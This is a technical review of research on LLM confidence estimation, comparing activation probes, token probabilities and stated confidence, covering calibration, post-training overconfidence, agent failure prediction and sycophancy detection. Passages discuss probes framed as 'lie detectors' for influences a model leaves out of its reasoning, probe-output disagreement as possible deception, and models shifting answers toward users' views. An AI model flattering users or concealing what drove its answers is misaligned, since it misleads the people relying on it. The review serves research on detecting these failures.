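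The disagreement test also handicaps the outside probe. If its score partly reflects whether the outside model itself succeeds, that part pushes the prediction in the wrong direction on every question in the subset. Some of the gap may therefore come from misleading outside activations rather than extra information in the model's own. Still, the outside activations can mislead in this way only if they contain something specific to the outside model, so the result is evidence that model-specific signals exist.

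In maths, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage over another model's, even on disagreements. High agreement between models can't explain this, because MATH had the lowest agreement of the five datasets. When Ashuach and colleagues added the larger Qwen3-32B as an outside model, the smaller models' own activations did worse than Qwen3-32B's by 0.090 to 0.173 on GSM1K disagreements. Their explanation is that success in maths depends on the structure of the problem, which any capable model can represent, whereas success in recall depends on what a particular model has stored.

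The difficulty objection applies at least as strongly to log-probabilities. Zenn and Geiping found that sequence probability predicts correctness across questions but hardly at all among repeated answers to one question. Two outside models could also produce a fairly well-calibrated score for DeepSeek-V3.2's maths solutions, so a useful probability doesn't have to come from the model that wrote the answer.

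### Errors about familiar subjects

Ashuach and colleagues also found that the factual advantage was absent in early layers, appeared at around layers 10 to 15 and grew from there, which fits a signal that builds up as the model retrieves a fact. But when they cut the questions down to names and nouns, the probes kept much of their performance on factual questions. A list of names doesn't specify the question, but the model can still recognize the people and places in it, so the probes may be partly detecting familiarity.

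Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested familiarity by separating two kinds of error. In an associated hallucination, a model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", a city it strongly associates with Obama. In an unassociated hallucination, it might produce "Portland" for a name it knows nothing about, just because that is a plausible city.

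To sort errors into these groups, they blocked later tokens from attending to the subject's name and measured how far the next-token distribution moved, using Jensen–Shannon divergence. They counted an error as associated if the distribution moved further than it did for the average correct answer. Of 12,293 prompts built from Wikidata, Llama-3-8B completed 3,506 correctly, made 1,406 associated errors and made 7,381 unassociated ones.

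The model's internal activations were similar for associated errors and correct answers. The vectors for the subject's name had about the same length in both cases, while those for unassociated errors were up to about 5% shorter. At layer 25, the average cosine similarity between last-token activations was about 0.2 among correct answers and about 0.2 among associated errors. It was higher among unassociated errors, at about 0.5, because without information about the subject, the activations mostly reflected the shared wording of the prompts.

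The next table gives each signal's AUROC for separating correct answers from each kind of error. Subject popularity is the average monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page.

| Signal | Llama-3-8B, associated | Llama-3-8B, unassociated | Mistral-7B, associated | Mistral-7B, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on last-token activation | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of answer tokens | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
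| Subject popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The familiarity explanation fits unassociated errors well. Page views, which require no access to the model, came within 0.06 to 0.08 of the probe. On associated errors, popularity and token probability did no better than guessing, so the objection is stronger against log-probabilities than against probes.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, rather than whether the result is true. "Mainly" is fair, but familiarity doesn't explain the probe's score of 0.63 to 0.69 on associated errors. Orgad and colleagues' probes did about as well at identifying questions to which a model kept giving the same wrong answer. Results from two quite different methods thus suggest that activations contain a weak signal about confident errors.

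The sorting method may exaggerate the contrast. Errors counted as associated only if they depended on the subject more than the average correct answer did, so they are an extreme group. A distribution concentrated on one token can probably also shift further than one already spread out. If so, the method would tend to put confident errors in the associated group, and token probability would fail on that group partly because of how the errors were sorted.

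Llama made more associated errors, the kind that is hard to detect, on popular subjects. For the least popular subjects, 94% of its completions were unassociated errors and only 1% were associated errors. For the most popular, the figures were 34% and 14%, so almost three in ten errors were associated. An evaluation on obscure trivia will therefore make probes and log-probabilities look better than they are for everyday questions.

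Training the model to refuse had the same problem. After Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to refuse on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new ones but only 28% of associated errors, about the same rate as for questions it had previously answered correctly (29.5%). Fine-tuning on associated errors instead raised their refusal rate to only 33%.

Negated sentences also help distinguish association from truth. A probe that detects the association between "Paris" and "France" would rate "Paris is not in France" as true. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found almost exactly this in layers 4 to 10. Probes trained on simple affirmative statements in these layers separated true from false nearly perfectly, but their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes from middle layers handled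 both kinds. High scores on the training task are therefore not enough to tell which of two layers contains something closer to truth.

### Two answers to the same question

Comparing two answers to one question removes both difficulty and familiarity. The second set of logic questions in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* shows how much difficulty can inflate a result. Activations from the first 48 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC by 0.153 over token log-probabilities alone, about three times the gain that remained once the baseline included facts about the question. (The method of combining activations with the baseline also changed, so difficulty may not account for the whole difference.)

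In pairs of correct and wrong answers to the same question, the probe ranked the correct answer higher 74% of the time, while the baseline of log-probabilities and question features did so only 52% of the time. Question difficulty could therefore fully explain the baseline's performance, but not the probe's. Still, the probe may not be detecting whether the model knows the answer. In 78% of a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer was the one that stated its conclusion first. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the others, so it may have detected that the model was rushing to a conclusion.

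Haste is also visible in the text, where a simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the original pairs correctly. The effect may also be specific to one model and task. On GSM8K, where the timing of the conclusion hardly differed between right and wrong answers, the probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly. On a closely related model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, it ranked 57% of 102 pairs correctly. Neither result is clearly different from chance.

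### A gain that depends on the model

A probe that reads only the question can't be tested by comparing answers to the same question, so the best check is whether it beats a classifier given the question's text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* ran this check on 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Some were about obscure facts that probably appeared in the models' training data but that the models were expected to get wrong. Without such questions, nearly all the errors would concern events after the training data ends, and a probe could succeed by detecting a recent year in the question.

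For Qwen3-1.7B, the gain over prompt features was at most about 3 percentage points, which is within the noise. Log-probabilities weren't a good alternative. They averaged about −0.10 per token for correct answers and −0.15 for the rest, and the two distributions overlapped heavily.

On balanced samples from two sets of factual questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, activations beat the prompt baseline by much more in Llama 3.2 3B than in Qwen3-1.7B. The margin was 24.9 points versus 4.4 on PopQA, and 21.3 versus 9.6 on TriviaQA. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3-4B is larger than Llama 3.2 3B and gained only 5.8 points on PopQA.

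Predicting refusals, which count as errors here, explains only a small part of the gain. Llama refused to answer 63% of the PopQA questions, but when refusals are excluded, its activations still gain 20.8 and 17.7 points, about 83% of the original margins. The study suggests that the gain comes from a stage of Llama 3's training in which developers trained the model to refuse questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly. This is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways, and no experiment isolates that stage.

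The large gain rules out the explanation that probes detect only difficulty that is evident from the question's wording. They could still be detecting familiarity, meaning how often the names in a question appeared in the model's training data. The model's activations may well reflect this, and a classifier that reads only the question's text can't fully infer it.

### Plausible falsehoods and a model's own answers

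A probe that has learned a feature correlated with truth, rather than truth itself, may fail on data where that correlation does not hold. Many false statements in Azaria and Mitchell's early dataset are absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", so a probe could do well on it by detecting sentences to which the language model assigns low probability.

*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* rebuilt the dataset without this cue. For each true statement, the researchers listed the alternatives from the same table and chose a false one that the language model gave a similar or higher probability (a perplexity at most 10% above that of the true statement). They also dropped facts that the model didn't seem to know.

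With Llama 2 7B, a probe trained on the original statements was 83% accurate on those statements and 74% accurate on the new ones. Training on the new statements raised accuracy on them to 77%. For OPT-6.7B, accuracy fell from 71% on the original statements to 65% on the new ones. These results support using activations, because the probes kept most of their accuracy on statements the researchers had chosen so that sentence probability would not separate true from false well.

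The second test was much less encouraging. The researchers sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question, had GPT-4o mini grade them, and kept the questions that the model answered correctly about half the time. They trained probes on answers to questions from all but one quiz website and tested them on the remaining site. Average accuracy was at most 59% for Llama 2 7B and 58% for OPT-6.7B, compared with about 50% for guessing.

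The low accuracy probably has more to do with the choice of questions than with a failure to transfer from templates to natural text, since these probes were also trained on model-written answers. If a model gets every question right half the time, the questions are all about equally hard for it, and a probe gains nothing by detecting difficulty. The accuracy may show roughly how much signal remains without that cue. It may also understate that signal, because the probes read the last token, and Orgad and colleagues found a considerably stronger signal at the tokens that state the answer.

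Log-probabilities would lose the same cue on such questions. The study doesn't report how well log-probabilities performed on the sampled answers, so it gives no reason to prefer them.

### Adding output features to help a probe transfer

Probes trained on one dataset often do badly on another, as Orgad and colleagues found for tasks that need different skills. One reason may be that the activation directions that predict correctness differ between datasets. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found that the directions for factual questions and for TruthfulQA were nearly at right angles in Qwen and Llama models. Log-probabilities need no training on labelled answers, so they can't overfit to them, and adding them to a probe might make it more robust.

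Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, added familiar output scores, which they call "data-agnostic features", to activations from Llama 2 7B and Mistral-7B. For short answers, the scores are the average and highest negative log-probability of the tokens and the average and highest entropy. For multiple choice, they are the sorted probabilities of the four option letters and the entropy over those letters. Ha and Vo gave these four or five numbers, along with the 4,096 coordinates of a middle-layer activation, to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

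These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 2 7B. TriviaQA and MMLU test factual knowledge, SQuAD and RACE test reading comprehension, and Winogrande and SWAG test common sense.

| Trained on | Tested on | Activations only | With output features | Activations only, trained on the test task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | TriviaQA | 0.669 | 0.782 | 0.796 |
| TriviaQA | SQuAD | 0.733 | 0.789 | 0.798 |
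| Winogrande | TriviaQA | 0.565 | 0.634 | 0.796 |
| RACE | MMLU | 0.663 | 0.681 | 0.718 |
| RACE | SWAG | 0.534 | 0.514 | 0.776 |

Adding four output features recovered most of the performance lost in transfers between trivia and reading comprehension, but transfers to or from common-sense tasks stayed poor. Across both models and all dataset combinations, adding these features raised the AUROC in 32 of 36 transfers. The four exceptions were all multiple-choice transfers with Llama 2 that involved SWAG.

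Ha and Vo traced the failures partly to how the classifier weighted its inputs. In the classifier trained on MMLU with Mistral-7B, the five output features contributed more to the predictions than any of the 4,096 activation coordinates, but in the one trained on SWAG with Llama 2, some activation coordinates contributed more than the output features. Training favors whatever signals work on the training data, whether or not they transfer to other tasks.

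The experiments don't include a classifier that uses the output features alone, so we can't tell whether the activations contributed anything to the improved transfers or whether the added features helped mainly by outweighing the activations. The second explanation is a serious possibility because Orgad and colleagues found that probes rarely beat an output-logit baseline on unfamiliar datasets.

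Some probes transfer well without help. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, probes for Llama 3.2 3B applied to a different dataset kept 81% of their margin over always guessing the more common label. For Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-1.7B, the average margin became negative, meaning the probes did worse on average than that guess. But all three datasets consist of short factual questions, so the Llama probes' success may not extend beyond factual recall.

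Log-probabilities avoid only part of this problem. The average log-probability, for example, can be computed on any task, but its relation to correctness still varies between tasks. Zenn and Geiping found a negative relation on instruction-following for models without post-training. A cut-off that suits one-word answers may also reject every good paragraph.

### From answers to actions

When a language model acts as an agent, it takes many steps, such as searching a website or calling a program, and each result affects the next step. It is unknown whether a probe trained on question answering can detect if such actions are right. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 120 papers, then ran a targeted search, and found no study that had tested this transfer for long sequences of tool use. They rightly call this a gap in the literature, not evidence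 that such transfer is impossible.

Probes trained on agents' own runs can work. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) used such probes to predict whether a run would eventually fail. In TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, the AUROC after the first round was 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.591 after the first round to 0.896 after the third. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that a linear probe could detect whether a task required a tool, even when the model then did not act accordingly.

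Neither result shows that a general correctness signal carries over from answers to actions, because the probes were trained and tested on the same kind of task. Task difficulty is again a possible explanation. An agent has done very little after a single round, so a probe that predicts failure at that point may have detected a hard task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) keeps all runs of a task on the same side of the train-test split and compares its probes with a baseline that uses only the length of the run so far. The split prevents a probe from memorising tasks, but the probe could still learn what hard tasks look like. Comparing successful and failed runs of the same task would be a stricter test.

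Actions can also fail in ways that quiz answers can't. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) points out that an agent can issue an invalid command, and that untrusted tool outputs or conflicting instructions can distort its decisions. A probe that detects whether the model is recalling a familiar fact would probably not detect either problem.

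Output scores have much the same problem. A model can give every token of a command a high probability and still fail because the website has changed since its last step. Semantic entropy is also hard to apply because, as Lin and colleagues note, different database queries can return the same result and identical calls can return different ones. Grouping actions by meaning therefore requires a separate definition of "the same action" for each kind of task. In Lin and colleagues' experiments with four models, asking the agent for its confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had taken.

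## Which signal gives the better estimate of confidence?

A score that does badly on a new task may have stopped ranking right answers above wrong ones, or it may still rank them well but give the wrong probabilities. Wrong probabilities are much easier to fix than a poor ranking, so researchers measure the two separately, usually with AUROC for ranking and the expected calibration error (ECE) for calibration:

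ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − average confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in confidence group b, and N is the total.

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.6 produces an ECE of zero but doesn't help identify the 40 errors. Giving every right answer 0.99 and every wrong one 0.95 produces a perfect AUROC of 1. However, the average confidence is then 0.974, so the ECE is 0.374 if all the answers fall into one group.

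The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so it depends on both ranking and calibration. Lower is better, and the constant score gets 0.24 while the perfect ranking gets 0.36. The perfect ranking is still more valuable, because changing 0.99 to 1 and 0.95 to 0 would remove all its error, whereas changing the constant would still give every answer the same confidence.

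### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to correct probabilities. It divides every logit by a temperature T, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling:

p_T(i) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) points out that this formula needs only the probabilities, so an evaluator can use it without the logits. For example, if two options have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the formula at a temperature of 2 uses their square roots, 0.975 and 0.224. The 0.95 becomes 0.975 / (0.975 + 0.224) ≈ 0.81. Similarly, a probability of 0.80 becomes 0.67. With two options, scaling changes the confidence values but not their ranking.

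With more than two options, temperature scaling keeps the order of the options within each question, so the model's choices stay the same, but it can change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose one question has option probabilities of 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19, and another has 0.60, 0.40 and almost zero. At a temperature of 2, the top probabilities become 0.47 and 0.55, so the second question now has the higher confidence.

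Evaluators choose the temperature that minimises the average −log p of the right answers in a labelled calibration set. If a model gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.95 on every two-way question but is right only 81% of the time, the best temperature is about 2. A small calibration set can make overconfidence worse, because if it contains no mistakes, the best temperature is zero, which makes the model completely certain. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that this correction, which adjusts only one number, was often the most effective of the methods it tested.

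### What post-training does to token probabilities

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains an early comparison of a model's output probabilities before and after post-training. On a subset of MMLU, the probabilities that the pre-trained model gave to the options A to D closely matched how often those options were correct. After post-training, the match was much worse.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same effect in six newer open-weight models. They ran each post-trained model with a plain text prompt and again in the usual chat format, to separate the effect of the training from that of the format. These are the calibration errors of the option probabilities on MMLU:

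| Model | Before post-training | After, plain prompt | After, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, post-training raised the error by 0.131 and the chat format added another 0.027, while accuracy rose by 3.7 and 1.1 percentage points. Gemma 3 4B was right 58% of the time in chat format, so its error of 0.42 is what we would expect if it gave its choice a probability of 1 on every question. (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe the measure as covering all four options, but a model that was always certain would then score only 0.21, so the figures seem to cover just the chosen option.)

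Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why pre-training tends to produce calibrated probabilities. It minimises cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the text that actually follows. If a model gave an answer 70% when it was right only 60% of the time, lowering that probability would reduce the loss, so training should remove such gaps when they are easy to learn. Training that rewards good answers doesn't have this property. Suppose that A is right for 70% of some kind of question and B for the other 30%, and the model chooses A with probability q:

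average cross-entropy = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.7

average reward = 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1

The reward pushes the model to always choose A, even though A is wrong 30% of the time. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which also encourages confident guessing.

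To test their explanation, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Comparing three versions of Mistral 7B helps to identify which kind of post-training harms calibration. The base model and a version trained further on example answers, with the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining, were better calibrated than a version that also had direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the preferred of two answers.

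Reasoning before the answer also upset the calibration of base models on maths, but made them underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, even when it made up much less than 100% of the samples. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest this happens because a model can learn to adjust its confidence only if it can predict which answers it will give before it starts writing, which is hard when the answer depends on a long calculation.

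### Confidence stated in words

Asking a post-trained model how confident it is doesn't avoid the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked their six models about each MMLU option in turn, using P(True), a percentage, or a phrase from "very low" to "very high". The average calibration errors for these three methods were 0.29, 0.61 and 0.50 in chat format, compared with 0.10, 0.39 and 0.34 for the base models. Three of every four options were wrong, so a model that tends to call any option correct does especially badly on this test, and the errors are not comparable with those in the table.

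Models were also more confident in an answer when researchers inserted it in the model's turn of the conversation rather than the user's. The average difference was 0.16 for P(True), 0.18 for percentages and 0.27 for phrases. Moving the answer to the user's turn reduced the calibration error by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively, without requiring labels or training.

Stated confidence and accuracy may depend on different information. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes on Qwen-2.5-7B explained up to 85% of the variance in the model's stated confidence and up to 55% of the variance in its accuracy. The two probes' directions were at right angles, but random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles too, so this result shows only that the two directions are about as unrelated as random ones.

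### Three signals on the same answers

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, compared token probability, stated confidence and a probe on two models that reason before answering, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. They trained the probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, using the activation at the last token before the answer. They then tested it on other TriviaQA questions and on three unfamiliar sets of factual questions. Qwen3-14B got 73% of the TriviaQA answers right, but only 27%, 44% and 7% on the other sets. These are its calibration errors:

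| Signal | TriviaQA | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.251 | 0.695 |
| Stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.542 |
| Stated confidence, recalibrated on TriviaQA | 0.013 | 0.274 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.015 | 0.056 |

The recalibration used isotonic regression, which replaces each score with an observed accuracy and never maps a higher score to a lower accuracy. After recalibration, stated confidence was as well calibrated as the probe on TriviaQA, so the probe's advantage over raw stated confidence on familiar data may come mostly from having labels. On unfamiliar data, the probe did much better than the recalibrated confidence. Labels can't explain that difference, because both methods used labelled TriviaQA answers.

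However, the average somewhat overstates how well the probe works. On SimpleQA, where accuracy was 7%, the probe's calibration error was 0.075, while giving every answer a confidence of zero would have produced a lower error of 0.066. The result on EntityQuestions is more convincing. The probe had a calibration error of 0.014 and an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.529 and 0.812 for stated confidence.

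Token probability did worst, probably because the model had already named the answer in its reasoning, which made the tokens of the final answer almost certain. Models that answer directly can give quite different results. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) found that the probability of the chosen MMLU option had an AUROC of 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.79 for Ministral-8B. Combining it with features from the activations raised these figures by only 0.003 and 0.005, but raised the AUROC for Qwen3-8B from 0.65 to 0.83. The best source of confidence therefore depends on the model, even among models of similar size on the same test.

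### When a probe and an output disagree

If a probe rates an answer as false but the model gives it a high probability, that does not by itself show that the model is deceptive. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) found that most disagreements between probes and outputs in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, occurred when one of the two had low confidence. High-confidence disagreements were rare on two of the three datasets, BoolQ and SciQ.

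The exception was CREAK, a set of true and false factual claims, where the probe was often confidently right when the output was confidently wrong. But the probe also made many errors on CREAK, and the outputs were right only 50% to 51% of the time, no better than guessing. A badly placed threshold, like the one Villuri and colleagues found in Qwen3-0.6B, could produce this pattern even if the model had no hidden belief. Liu and colleagues also thought better prompts would change the result.

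Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, and training on labels also helped. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL on labelled answers, its outputs beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. A weighted average of the two signals, with the weight chosen on 500 examples, beat the probe alone in four of six cases. For GPT-J on SciQ, accuracy was 84.1% for the output, 88.6% for the probe and 90.5% for the combination. The two signals therefore made partly different errors, which is a more ordinary explanation for their disagreement than deception.

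### Confidence in forecasts

Forecasting is a natural test of calibration because people use the probability as well as the answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on questions about news events, most accompanied by retrieved articles. The models were Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained for forecasting, and two GLM models without forecasting training. The only baseline was each model's stated probability, without recalibration.

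| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The probes were better calibrated than the stated probabilities for all three models. When the 8B forecaster stated a probability of 0.93, for instance, it was right 70% of the time. But its stated probabilities ranked answers as well as the probe did, so recalibrating them might have removed most of the gap. For the two GLM models, the probes also ranked answers better, but some of the models' reasoning already contained a draft answer or a probability. After the researchers removed those cases, the probes' gain in AUROC was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, and the smaller gain was not clearly different from zero.

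A separate test on competition maths used stronger baselines, including token log-probabilities and recalibrated stated confidence. For Qwen3-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.894, against 0.752 for the best baseline, and a calibration error of 0.083 against 0.270. For a version trained to state calibrated confidence, the probe still had the higher AUROC (0.929 against 0.865), but recalibrated stated confidence had the lower calibration error (0.125 against 0.143).

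Sarfati and colleagues also removed an article from the 8B forecaster's prompt, or added a misleading one, and compared how the probe's score and the stated probability changed. The two moved in the same direction in 84% of 1,792 cases. This figure measures agreement with changes in the model's own forecast, not how often the probe predicted events correctly. The size of the probe's changes had a correlation of 0.57 with the size of the forecast changes across all cases. For the written reasoning, which served as the baseline, the correlation was only 0.22 in the cases where an article was removed.

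In 107 cases, removing an article moved the forecast by more than 0.05 but changed the reasoning no more than repeated sampling would. The probe's output moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of these cases. The researchers' term for the probe, "lie detector", is too strong because a model can leave an influence out of its reasoning without intending to mislead. The experiment also didn't compare the probe with token probabilities, which take less compute and might have tracked the changes too.

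### Predicting what repeated sampling would find

*Semantic Entropy Probes* replaces the correctness label with a measure of the model's uncertainty, so training doesn't require known correct answers. For each training question, the researchers saved an activation from one answer, then sampled ten more answers and computed their semantic entropy. They split the entropies into "high" and "low" at the threshold that made the values within each group as similar as possible, and trained a linear probe to predict the group from the activation. The trained probe needs only one pass through the model to estimate whether its answers would vary in meaning.

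The probe can also use activations from the last token of the question, before the model writes anything. In one test with Llama 2 7B, adding a passage that contained the answer cut the actual semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy also fell, from mostly around 0.9 without the passage, even though its training data included no such passages.

On familiar tasks, semantic entropy probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness. On new tasks with short answers, they did better than correctness probes, with average AUROC gains of 0.077 to 0.105 for four models from Phi-3 Mini to Llama 2 70B. They were less accurate than actual sampling, which takes about ten times as much computation. Like semantic entropy, they are unlikely to catch an error that the model repeats in every sample.

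The output is the probability that entropy is high, so converting it into the probability that an answer is wrong still requires labelled answers.

### Training a model to state the probe's estimate

Using a probe requires access to the model's activations each time. Xi and colleagues avoided this by using the probe only to prepare training data, a method they call Probe-SD. They sampled 20 reasoned answers per TriviaQA question, scored each with the probe, and replaced the model's stated confidence with the probe's score. In one example, the model answered with 85% confidence that York was the UK's first European City of Culture. The correct answer is Glasgow, and the probe's score lowered the stated confidence to 66%.

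Another model then discarded examples whose wording no longer fitted the number, such as "definitely true" next to 35%. Xi and colleagues trained the base version of the same model on 10,000 of the edited examples. For Qwen3-14B, the calibration error of the stated confidence fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA and from 0.542 to 0.113 on the other three datasets. Giving every answer to a question the average probe score for that question reduced the errors further, to 0.012 and 0.099. Training on examples with the original numbers only reduced the error on the other three datasets to 0.522, so the replaced numbers account for nearly all of the gain.

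Using each question's share of correct samples as the label produced an error of 0.227 on the other datasets, even though that share estimated accuracy on the training questions more closely than the probe did. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's scores are easier to learn because they come from information already in the model's activations. ConfTuner, a competing method, trains the final confidence number directly on correctness. Its calibration error (0.125) was slightly higher than that from training on the probe's scores, but it ranked answers better (an AUROC of 0.815 against 0.783).

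The probe was still overconfident about wrong answers that the model gave consistently. Its confidence averaged 0.67 when Qwen3-14B gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question under four different orders of the options. A model trained to state the probe's estimate also reproduces this error.

### Deciding when not to answer

A system can use a confidence score to withhold answers that score below a cut-off. If the score is a calibrated probability p that the answer is right, we can calculate the cut-off from the values we assign to right and wrong answers. For example, if a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one −9, showing an answer is worthwhile when p − 9(1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.9. Someone has to find the cut-off on labelled examples if the score only ranks answers.

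Huang and colleagues built their classifier to filter customer-support answers for Capital One, a US bank. They trained it with a loss for individual errors and, to encourage calibration, a penalty on the gap between average confidence and average accuracy in each batch. The system showed 70.1% of its answers, and 95% of those were correct.

Such a filter can hide many good answers. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers were right before filtering. The system would withhold 299 answers, about 234 of them right, and show 701, about 35 of them wrong. Whether the filter is worth using depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

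### When the data change

All three signals may need recalibration on new data, but stated confidence and the token probabilities of post-trained models need it most. Their raw values are often too high, and a correction fitted on one dataset can fail on the next. In the earlier example, a temperature of 2 corrected 0.95 to 0.81 because the model was right 81% of the time. If the model still gives 0.95 on harder questions but is right only 60% of the time, the same temperature still produces 0.81. Lowering the value to 0.60 would require a temperature of about 7.3.

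Xi and colleagues' probe did better because it gave lower scores to questions the model was less likely to answer correctly. It did so across sets of factual questions, but on a set of maths problems its probabilities became inaccurate even though its ranking held up. The probe on the 8B forecaster also gave less accurate probabilities on unfamiliar news. Its calibration error rose from 0.044 to 0.064 on sports questions and to 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera, though stated confidence was worse calibrated on both.

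A probe can therefore go longer without recalibration when the new questions resemble the old ones, but for a new kind of task the evaluator needs a fresh labelled sample, whichever signal they use. If the AUROC on that sample is still good, recalibration may be enough. If it is near 0.5, recalibration can only bring the confidence closer to the average accuracy, and the evaluator needs a different signal or a newly trained probe.

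## Which signal detects sycophancy?

Even a well-calibrated confidence score only estimates how likely an answer is to be right. It doesn't show why the model gave that answer. If a user suggests that Australia's capital is Sydney and the model agrees, the answer can have the same token probabilities whether or not the suggestion caused the error. Detecting sycophancy therefore usually requires running the model again without the user's opinion in the prompt.

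An answer that shifts towards a user's belief isn't always sycophantic. The belief is evidence, and it may be a good reason to change the answer when the model is uncertain. An evaluator therefore has to measure how far the answer moved and decide how much of that movement the evidence justifies.

### The shift in log-odds

The output-side method takes the model's probability for an answer without the user's opinion (p₀) and with it (p₁), and compares the log-odds:

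shift = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

If a wrong suggestion lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.8 to 0.5, the odds fall from 4 to 1, and the shift in log-odds is 0 − 1.39 = −1.39. A fall from 0.99 to 0.96 gives nearly the same shift, −1.42, because the odds again drop to about a quarter of their earlier value. The difference in probability is ten times smaller in the second case, so using it would make a confident model look much less affected by the user.

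In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) apply this formula to the outcome the user predicts, so a positive value means the model moved towards the user's prediction. They asked models to forecast how conversations would end and to judge whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable. The probabilities are percentages that the models stated, not token probabilities, so the method works with text-only access but has the weaknesses of stated confidence.

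Each question was asked three ways to separate sycophancy from a reasonable response to evidence: with no opinion, with an opinion attributed to a named third person, and with the same opinion attributed to the user. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.8 with no opinion, 0.6 when a third person disagrees with it, and 0.5 when the user does. The third person's view changes the log-odds of the correct answer by −0.98, and only the further change of −0.41 depends on the user being the source.

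This control can greatly change the estimate of sycophancy. GPT-4o mini shifted towards the user's opinion by 0.40 on average, but 0.32 of that shift also occurred when the opinion was a third person's. Llama 3.2 3B shifted by 0.55 towards the user's opinion and 0.08 away from the third person's, so its whole shift depended on the opinion being the user's.

The control isn't perfect. A user may know more or less about the matter than a stranger, which would justify a different response. Atwell and colleagues acknowledge that mentioning only one person's opinion may hint that the user shares it, so responses in the third-person condition may also be somewhat sycophantic.

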